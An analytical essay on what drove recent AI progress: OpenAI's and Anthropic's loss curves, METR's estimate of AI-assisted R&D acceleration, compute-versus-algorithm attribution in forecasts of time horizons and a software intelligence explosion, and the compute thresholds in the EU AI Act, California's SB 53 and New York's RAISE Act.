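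The earlier decline was also uneven. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, a rate of at least 0.06 a year. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 differed little from GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A single line through both periods gives a decline of 0.022 a year, which describes neither well. OpenAI's curve looks more like a fall, a pause and another fall than slow progress that suddenly sped up.

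A sevenfold change in slope also doesn't mean that OpenAI's training became seven times as productive. Under the basic scaling law, the amount of compute equivalent to a drop in loss depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody has published for OpenAI's code. If the scaling exponent is 0.1, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 6 times the compute with an irreducible loss of zero, but about 95 times with an irreducible loss of 0.5.

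### Could the measurement be wrong?

One possible error comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI replaced its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information and is harder to predict, so a model that predicts the whole file equally well has a loss per token about 11% higher, which would raise GPT-4's loss from 0.91 to 1.01.

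An uncorrected tokenizer change would have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the trend before 2026 look too flat and the ratio of the slopes too large. It would not explain why loss fell in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. Because every model is tested on the same sample, an unusually easy or difficult passage affects all of them, which makes comparisons between models more reliable than the individual figures. But a small sample of one company's code may not represent other code, let alone other text.

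The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. One objection is that recent models train with more emphasis on code. Their loss on code would then fall faster than their loss on ordinary writing, and the curve would exaggerate their general progress.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examined this objection with 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for tokenizer differences. The three measures correlated strongly, and the choice among them hardly affected how well loss predicted capability.

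That makes code less likely to be a misleading measure. But Ivanov had no access to OpenAI's base models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's loss on ordinary text fell as steeply as its loss on code. Lourie and colleagues found earlier that the choice of test text can reverse a comparison between datasets, so it would be useful to have OpenAI's curve on several kinds of text.

Another weakness is that the chart dates models by their release or evaluation, but companies finish pretraining some time before release. If OpenAI shortened that delay in 2026, loss would appear to fall faster even if each new base model was no better than expected.

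### A pause, then a backlog

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks publicly known events explain most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and used its expanded computing capacity for one or more larger training runs.

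The dates allow this account, because gw estimates that five to six months separate Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. gw calls the account the null hypothesis that other explanations have to improve on, without insisting that it is true.

OpenAI's long flat stretch supports gw. Between GPT-4's release and November 2026, loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, an average of about 0.04 a year. That is about twice METR's slow rate and a quarter of its fast rate. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the decline should slow towards roughly this average once the backlog is gone, but it should stay steep if research has become permanently faster.

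Larger runs add compute, while stored research lowers the loss that a given amount of compute can reach, so they are separate causes even if they arrived together. GPT-4.5 shows how hard it is to separate their effects. OpenAI released this unusually large model in February 2025, and Mowshowitz reads its loss as similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. On that reading, some of the 2026 decline in loss only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached. If GPT-5.5 is smaller than GPT-4.5, better methods or data must have made up for the difference in size, but OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model.

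### Better methods, better data or help from AI

Better data is plausibly part of the backlog. In the experiment with yearly recipes and datasets, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that newer data helped small models more than newer recipes did. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some gains from unglamorous work, such as deciding how much code to put in the training mix. More code would probably lower the loss on OpenAI's test set in particular, so this explanation overlaps with the suspicion that the acceleration is an artifact of the test set.

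AI systems may also have sped up the research itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, and Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that he expects AI to contribute to them. This forecast is weak evidence about 2026, but it suggests that Pachocki thinks AI's largest effect on pretraining is still to come.

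The timing makes it harder to credit AI with the start of the acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) guesses that an improvement in pretraining methods takes three to six months longer to show up than one in post-training. To cause a break in February 2026, AI would have to have been speeding up pretraining research by the second half of 2025. OpenAI's heaviest internal use of AI came later. From a chart published by the company, dprkay estimates that AI spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between July 10 and August 15, 2026, to $7,500 a day. Use on that scale could help sustain the decline, but it came too late to have started it.

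Cotra and colleagues say that more data would help to interpret the curve. Raschka asks for the same chart with training FLOP in place of dates. That chart would show whether the newer models lie on the older models' scaling curve, as they should if larger training runs alone explain the decline. It could not show whether people or AI systems found any improvements in method. To determine that, outsiders would need to know when and how OpenAI first tested each improvement.

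### Anthropic's curve as a comparison

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, answered OpenAI on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that METR then updated its analysis. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

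The two companies used different test data, so the levels and slopes of their loss curves aren't directly comparable, but the shapes are still informative. If a general change in AI research had caused all of OpenAI's break, a company with similar tools should show a similar break. Anthropic's weaker break suggests that the pause and catch-up at OpenAI account for much of the sevenfold figure. But if Anthropic's loss also fell faster without such a pause, something both companies share, such as better data or AI assistance, probably contributed too.

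### Models with equal loss and unequal scores

Loss leaves out whatever a model learns after pretraining. Three OpenAI models come close to a natural experiment on this point, in which differences that arose for other reasons stand in for a planned comparison. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss, but Epoch AI's capability index gives them 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either and scores 137. The models fill three cells of the kind of table that a developer would need to study an interaction:

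| Pretraining loss | Without large-scale reasoning training | With large-scale reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to GPT-4o's | 127 (GPT-4o) | 149 (o3) |
| Lower | 137 (GPT-4.5) | No matching model |

The pretraining improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 adds 10 points (down the first column), while reinforcement learning adds 22 (across the first row). According to Techkoll, Kaplan concludes more generally that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss.

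OpenAI never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5, so it is unknown how the gains from better pretraining and from reinforcement learning would combine. If they simply added up, such a model would score 159. The score could be higher if a better base model makes reinforcement learning more effective, or lower if the two kinds of training partly teach the same skills.

The comparison across the first row also includes more than reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation while answering, and long written reasoning all arrived within a few months. o3 scores higher partly because it writes much more before it answers. The 22 points are best understood as the combined effect of all three changes, since a model needs training to make good use of the extra text.

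Ivanov's 19 open models give an estimate that doesn't depend on one pair. Ivanov fitted an equation of this form:

ECI = a − k × loss + b × release date

With loss held constant, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their progress (52%, interval 35 to 75%) was not reflected in lower loss. The equation fitted the scores well, with an R² of 0.90.

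As in the other regressions on published models, k and b are hard to separate in Ivanov's, because newer models tend to have both lower loss and better post-training. Ivanov's result also changed more when the sample contained only one developer's models, although 52% stayed within the error margins. The 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 took about 11 months. That is more than three times Ivanov's yearly rate, perhaps because reinforcement learning brought an unusually large gain when companies first applied it at scale.

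Kaplan also claims, more broadly, that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. The supporting evidence is Anthropic's knowledge of its own training runs: most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and public estimates of their compute were typically too high. If compute grew less than outsiders thought while capability rose as measured, regressions based on those estimates have overstated compute's contribution.

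This is a subtraction rather than an ablation, so it again attributes gains from better data to algorithms, and here it does the same with gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. That is consistent with the claim, because companies find better algorithms by running experiments that use compute, and the FLOP count for a finished model omits most of that compute.

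### Why the indices did not bend

If loss reflects general ability, a sharp break in loss should produce a break in capability scores. No such break appeared in early 2026 in either the ECI or METR's own capability index, the MCI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses the MCI to track public models.

Three METR researchers offered an explanation on December 5, in a research note that received less review than METR's reports. According to Techkoll, they propose that models differ in how well the base model predicts text and how well the finished model uses additional output tokens. On both indices, a model can write at length before it answers, so using those tokens better can raise its score without changing its loss. The balance between these two abilities has varied over time across OpenAI's models.

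Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index rose by 16 points in each of two years. In the first year, 2 points came from lower loss and 14 from better use of output. In the second, 12 came from lower loss and 4 from better use of output. The index would follow a straight line even though loss fell much faster in the second year.

This matches Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's curve, that apart from GPT-4.5, progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. But the explanation works only if gains from output use happened to slow down by about as much as gains from pretraining sped up. dprkay suggests a simpler possibility, that the index itself tends to produce straight lines because researchers write new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and developers train models in response to benchmarks.

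Researchers could test METR's idea by giving every OpenAI model the same small allowance of output tokens. If it is right, scores should start rising faster in early 2026, when loss began to fall faster. When Epoch AI studied the 2024 acceleration, it found no speedup on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The result shows that an acceleration can depend on how a test lets models work, although WeirdML V2 doesn't isolate the effect of the number of output tokens.

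### One speedup at each company

The capability indices had already accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI reports that the ECI's growth rate nearly doubled in April, around the arrival of reasoning models, and that METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, accelerated by 40% in October.

In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's trend became about twice as steep in 2024, and OpenAI then led for long enough that its trend was almost the same as the industry's. Anthropic's trend showed no break in 2024 but also became about twice as steep in late 2025.

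OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace of progress once. If the industry had sped up in 2024 for one reason and again in 2025 for another, progress should now be about four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that the break at Anthropic may be the same speedup from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later. Anthropic now improves faster than OpenAI, but its trend was already slightly steeper before the break.

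The argument is attractive because it needs only one cause, but it rests on noisy scores for models from two companies. Anthropic had released a model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation works only if Anthropic did not use reinforcement learning on a sufficient scale until later that year. To check this, outsiders would need to know how much compute Anthropic used for reinforcement learning on each model.

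### METR's study of Anthropic

METR had proposed a different main cause after a study inside Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

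METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or, METR suggests, its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

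METR guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the additional growth, and Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, they would still be improving about 1.18 times as fast as before. Under the estimate that includes all developers, AI would supply only 0.32 of an extra 0.4. So an error in the size of the acceleration changes the estimated effect of AI even if the 80% is right.

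*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This doesn't count against nostalgebraist's explanation, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making its total compute grow faster. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025, when nostalgebraist places Anthropic's break. The two accounts therefore disagree less about how the acceleration began than about what has driven it since.

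The shape of the trend after the break could help distinguish the two explanations. A single improvement in training should produce a new, steeper straight line, while AI systems that speed up research should make the trend keep getting steeper as they improve. nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line after Anthropic's break, but the data covers only about a year.

dprkay redrew METR's chart on the assumption that Anthropic's Mythos, a model family larger than its Opus models, had caused a sudden jump in capability. METR argues against a jump as the only cause of the acceleration. In dprkay's version, the data fits well with a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, or 1.69 times if AI assistance takes ten weeks to have an effect. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate. Because the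 error bars are wide, dprkay also allows for the possibility of noise.

Hiring is another possible cause. METR quotes 11 researchers, and dprkay notes that two of them mentioned it. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other placed it in the top two. More researchers would raise the pace even without help from AI, and the new hires might also be the people who use AI most.

Readers can't check METR's 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remain uncertain. One Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation for the acceleration appears in the published text only as a redacted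 "non-AI factor".

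## How attribution changes forecasts

Two forecasters who agree on how fast AI has improved can still expect different futures if they attribute the improvement to different causes. If larger training runs produced most of it, progress will slow when companies run short of money, chips or power. If better methods produced most of it, progress could continue on the same hardware. The two forecasts will match for as long as compute keeps growing and methods keep improving at their past rates.

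### A compute slowdown

Forecasters often use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. Suppose two forecasters agree that compute has grown fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute has grown twelvefold a year. Compute growth then slows to twofold a year, which is half the old rate on a logarithmic scale.

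If compute growth slows from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, the capability forecast depends on what drives algorithmic progress, assumed here to have raised efficiency 3-fold a year. A forecaster who thinks this progress comes from researchers' ideas expects efficiency to keep growing 3-fold, so growth in effective compute falls from 12-fold to 6-fold a year. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so the new pace is ln 6 / ln 12, or 72% of the old one. A forecaster who thinks algorithmic progress depends on compute growth expects both to halve on a logarithmic scale. Efficiency then grows by √3, or about 1.7-fold, a year and effective compute by about 3.5-fold, which is 50% of the old pace.

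| Scenario | Compute per year | Efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Share of old pace | Effective compute after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | ×4 | ×3 | ×12 | 100% | ×249,000 |
| Slowdown, algorithms independent | ×2 | ×3 | ×6 | 72% | ×7,800 |
| Slowdown, algorithms half dependent | ×2 | ×2.3 | ×4.6 | 61% | ×2,000 |
| Slowdown, algorithms fully dependent | ×2 | ×1.7 | ×3.5 | 50% | ×500 |

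After five years, the two forecasters' estimates of effective compute differ by a factor of about 16.

### METR's time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues take the second forecaster's view in predicting METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability, such as 50%. The forecasting model has two equations:

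Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. λ measures how much additional experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. When training and experimental compute grow together, the time horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

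The second equation has no term for researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck in research, though they acknowledge that others may contest this. When they added human staff, growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The result would change if AI systems did much of the research. With the same constants, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep the time horizon growing at its earlier pace. No company could hire that fast, but a growing number of AI researchers might make up the difference.

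The researchers tested part of their model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and one shared slope fitted both families well (R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for how the developers had divided compute between model size and data). Most of the time horizons were estimates from other benchmarks. The test supports the first equation but provides no evidence for the disputed claim that compute drives algorithmic progress.

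Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, they forecast that AI agents will reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. They also found tentative evidence that additional compute brings smaller gains at larger scales. Allowing for this lengthened the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

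These dates were forecast in November 2025 and already look too late. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The model assumes that the time horizon has grown at a constant rate, but Epoch AI has since found that this growth sped up in late 2024. The predicted delays depend on the claim that algorithmic progress follows compute growth, so they could be right even if the baseline date is wrong.

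### The compute behind past innovations

If algorithmic progress needs compute, past innovations should have required a lot of it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute for the experiments in the papers that introduced them. The original Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

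Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under strict compute limits. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and a similar share with no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. This favours the first forecaster. However, among innovations that did need training runs, the compute used grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

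The totals leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so the research used more compute than they show. Researchers with less compute might also have used it more carefully. A more basic problem is that Barnett's count weights every innovation equally, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the measured progress to only two. Of these, the Transformer took little compute to develop, but DeepMind used 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to confirm the Chinchilla rule in a full-size model.

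The compute needed to find a method also differs from the compute needed to benefit from it, since most of the Transformer's estimated advantage over the LSTM appears only in large training runs. A compute slowdown could therefore reduce measured algorithmic progress even if researchers had as many good ideas as before.

Methods whose benefit grows with scale might be harder to recognize because, as Gundlach and colleagues note, they can look unremarkable in small tests. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. It brought little benefit to the small models of 2019 but became important as models grew. In Josephson's own tests on a 165-million-parameter model, three methods that work at any scale gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. Josephson compares this with a gain of 10 to 50 for the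 Transformer at large scale, a figure taken from published work because the tests covered only one small model size.

### An intelligence explosion without more hardware

The disagreement matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as AI systems improving AI algorithms at an accelerating pace without additional hardware. Whether progress would accelerate depends largely on the return to research:

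r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

The return to research, r, is the ratio λ/β in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling their efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is 2, for example, the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as much research, but the workforce has doubled, so it takes about 0.7 times as long. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much research and twice as long.

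Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. They add that the limited data would rule out an explosion if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but researchers don't know whether experiments need to grow that much.

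Scale-dependent gains weaken the case for a software intelligence explosion because they inflate the numerator of r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts. Suppose the method is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and by 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A forecaster who measures the gain after companies have scaled up attributes the full factor of 4 to research, although much of it came from the extra compute. In a software explosion, compute would stay roughly constant, so a new method could not gain value from larger training runs.

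The correction could be large for estimates that cover many years. Forethought's estimate of past progress is a doubling time of about 7 months with growing compute, but 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Halving r would lower its range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.6–0.95, below the threshold. That correction is probably too large, because a company with automated researchers would have far more than 10^18 FLOP for each run.

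### Davidson's reply and the missing data

Davidson accepts the objection but expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably compare their new methods with recent ones. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, the company records a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, it should run the 2026 methods with 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the resulting model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

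On a logarithmic scale, 2.5 is 24% less than 3.3, so the correction would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9. Even in Davidson's example, correcting a yearly comparison could change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. More frequent comparisons reduce the bias, because the methods and the compute both change less from one comparison to the next. If both changed steadily, comparing every three months would leave about a quarter of the bias, so the correction would be about 7% and r would fall only from 1.2 to 1.1.

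The reply therefore works for companies that measure progress every few months, as Davidson guesses they do. It is a weaker defense of outsiders' estimates from public models, which span many years and a huge increase in compute.

Davidson asks companies to publish the missing comparison, which requires measuring how their new algorithms perform at the previous generation's compute and how the old ones scale. In the example, the additional run would take a third of the new model's training compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask for similar measurements at several scales, the training compute of models since 2024, and a breakdown of research spending by staff, experiments and running AI systems. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports. Companies may resist because these figures would also show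 competitors how far their methods have advanced.

Other considerations could make an explosion more likely. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that many estimates of r assume efficiency improves 3x a year. If the true figure is 10x, as Ho guesses, and research inputs grew as assumed, r roughly doubles. The scale objection may also be weaker for gains from better data, since automated researchers might build better training problems without larger runs. Ho still considers an explosion less likely than before, because so much measured progress may have come from scaling up a few methods. Forethought adds that larger training runs may make new kinds of improvement possible. If an explosion began when companies could train with 10^32 FLOP, researchers might find methods that are useless at 10^27, and past rates of progress would be a poor guide to it.

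### Errors that matter and errors that cancel

The most serious attribution error for a forecast is misjudging whether algorithmic progress would continue without compute growth. In the example at the start of this section, one forecaster expects progress to continue at 72% of its old pace after compute growth slows, while the other expects 50%. The error has no effect if compute keeps growing fourfold a year, because both forecasters expect effective compute to grow twelvefold a year.

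The same is true of errors in dividing past progress between compute and time. In the earlier example, scores rose 10 points a year while compute grew tenfold a year. A forecaster who credits compute with all 10 points and one who credits compute with 2 and time with 8 both expect 10 points a year if the trend continues. If compute growth slows to about 3.2-fold a year, which is half the rate on a log scale, the first expects 5 points a year and the second expects 9.

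Errors in the compute figures can also cancel. If outsiders overestimate the compute of every model by a factor of three, the growth rate stays the same and so does a forecast based on it. If they overestimate it only for recent models, compute growth looks too fast. Jared Kaplan has said that public estimates for Claude models were typically too high, but it is hard to tell how this affects forecasts without knowing whether the error has grown.

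Scale dependence doesn't affect every forecast. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) examines how developers with smaller budgets could catch up with the leaders. It treats better algorithms and data as a multiplier on pretraining compute, and argues that adding scale-dependent progress would only multiply one of its growth rates by a constant, leaving its results unchanged. Crediting better data to algorithms also does no harm to a forecast as long as both keep improving. That attribution does matter if data runs short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

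Some errors only partly cancel. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI must help researchers before progress can accelerate without more staff or compute. They set r at 1, with efficiency and research inputs both tripling each year, and assume the ECI rises 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). To reach the threshold, each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15% (1/6.5). They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents arrived, but think it has been rising.

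A forecaster who believes that algorithms improve faster might change only the first of these numbers, but consistency requires changing both. Suppose the ECI rises 16 points a year while compute grows fourfold. If each factor of e adds 6.5 points, compute explains 9 of the 16 points, and the other 7 imply that efficiency grows about 3-fold a year. If each factor of e adds only 4 points, compute explains 5.5, and the remaining 10.5 imply that efficiency grows about 14-fold. Putting 14 into the formula but keeping 6.5 points lowers the threshold to 6.5%, which is below the estimated 9% and would mean that self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. Changing both numbers gives a threshold of 10.5%, which is still above the estimate.

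## Laws triggered by training compute, and proposed alternatives

A compute threshold is a quantity of training compute above which a developer has extra legal duties. Lawmakers who use one assume that training compute predicts capability well enough to decide who should have those duties. If they divide past progress wrongly between compute and methods, a law based only on compute can go wrong even while both keep growing at their old rates, whereas a forecaster who makes the same mistake can still predict correctly under those conditions.

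Training compute predicts capability only loosely. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between models from the same developer and period. An efficient model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds, could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both.

### What the laws count and require

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a group that includes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Exceeding this threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law.

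California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025) sets its training-compute threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. KPMG (2026) reports that New York's governor adopted most of California's provisions to give the states a common benchmark, and that perhaps only a few companies meet the compute and revenue thresholds.

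| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (FLOP) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year for most duties | Over $500 million a year |
| Compute counted | Pretraining, fine-tuning, synthetic data | First training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material changes | Largely as in California |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
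| Who can change the number | European Commission | Legislature | Legislature |

Under SB 53, anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Those with more than $500 million in revenue are "large frontier developers", who must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of the models. Only large frontier developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

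California's legislators kept control of the definition of a covered developer. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust it by regulation. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that amendments removed this power and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. The California Department of Technology now has to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but can only recommend changes.

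Near a threshold, whether a law covers a model can depend on which compute the law counts. By the simple formula, DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, just under the EU's threshold. Another 3% from post-training or synthetic data would put it over. The same model would be at about a tenth of California's threshold, so no plausible counting rule would make it a frontier model there.

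Congress has passed no comparable law, but a bill that Anthropic drafted would also use a compute threshold. The draft, which circulated among congressional offices in October 2026, treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same two figures to define catastrophic risk.

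### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Suppose that a dangerous capability now takes ten times the threshold to reach, and that better methods and data cut the compute needed for any given capability by a factor of g each year. The compute needed falls to the threshold after

t = ln 10 / ln g

years. These are the results for three of the published estimates of g, with the compute needed after three years for a capability that now takes 10^27 FLOP:

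| Efficiency gain per year | Years until the capability reaches the threshold | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 20 times | 0.8 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

Estimates of catch-up progress are probably the most relevant to legislators, who need to know how soon anyone can reach a capability with less compute, including by learning from a stronger model's output. MIRI's median estimate is that the compute required falls 16-fold a year, or tenfold in about ten months, though this estimate is based on few models.

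If much of the measured progress appears only in large training runs, however, developers who stay below the threshold benefit less from it. Forethought gives a doubling time of 13 months for algorithmic efficiency at a constant 10^18 FLOP. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in 3.6 years. The fall is probably faster for models near a legal threshold, because all such thresholds are far above 10^18 FLOP.

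Falling compute needs are a reason to lower a threshold. But as budgets grow, more developers will cross a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

Which way the number should move depends on the purpose of the law. A law aimed at a fixed level of danger should lower its threshold as efficiency improves, while a law aimed at the few most advanced developers should raise it as the largest training runs grow. Suppose that efficiency grows threefold and the largest runs fourfold each year, and that both laws start at 10^26 FLOP:

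| Years later | Threshold for the same capability | Threshold for the same distance from the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

SB 53 mixes the two purposes. Its duties concern catastrophic risk, which depends on what a model can do, but its yearly review is supposed to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier". The legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

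### Claude models below California's line

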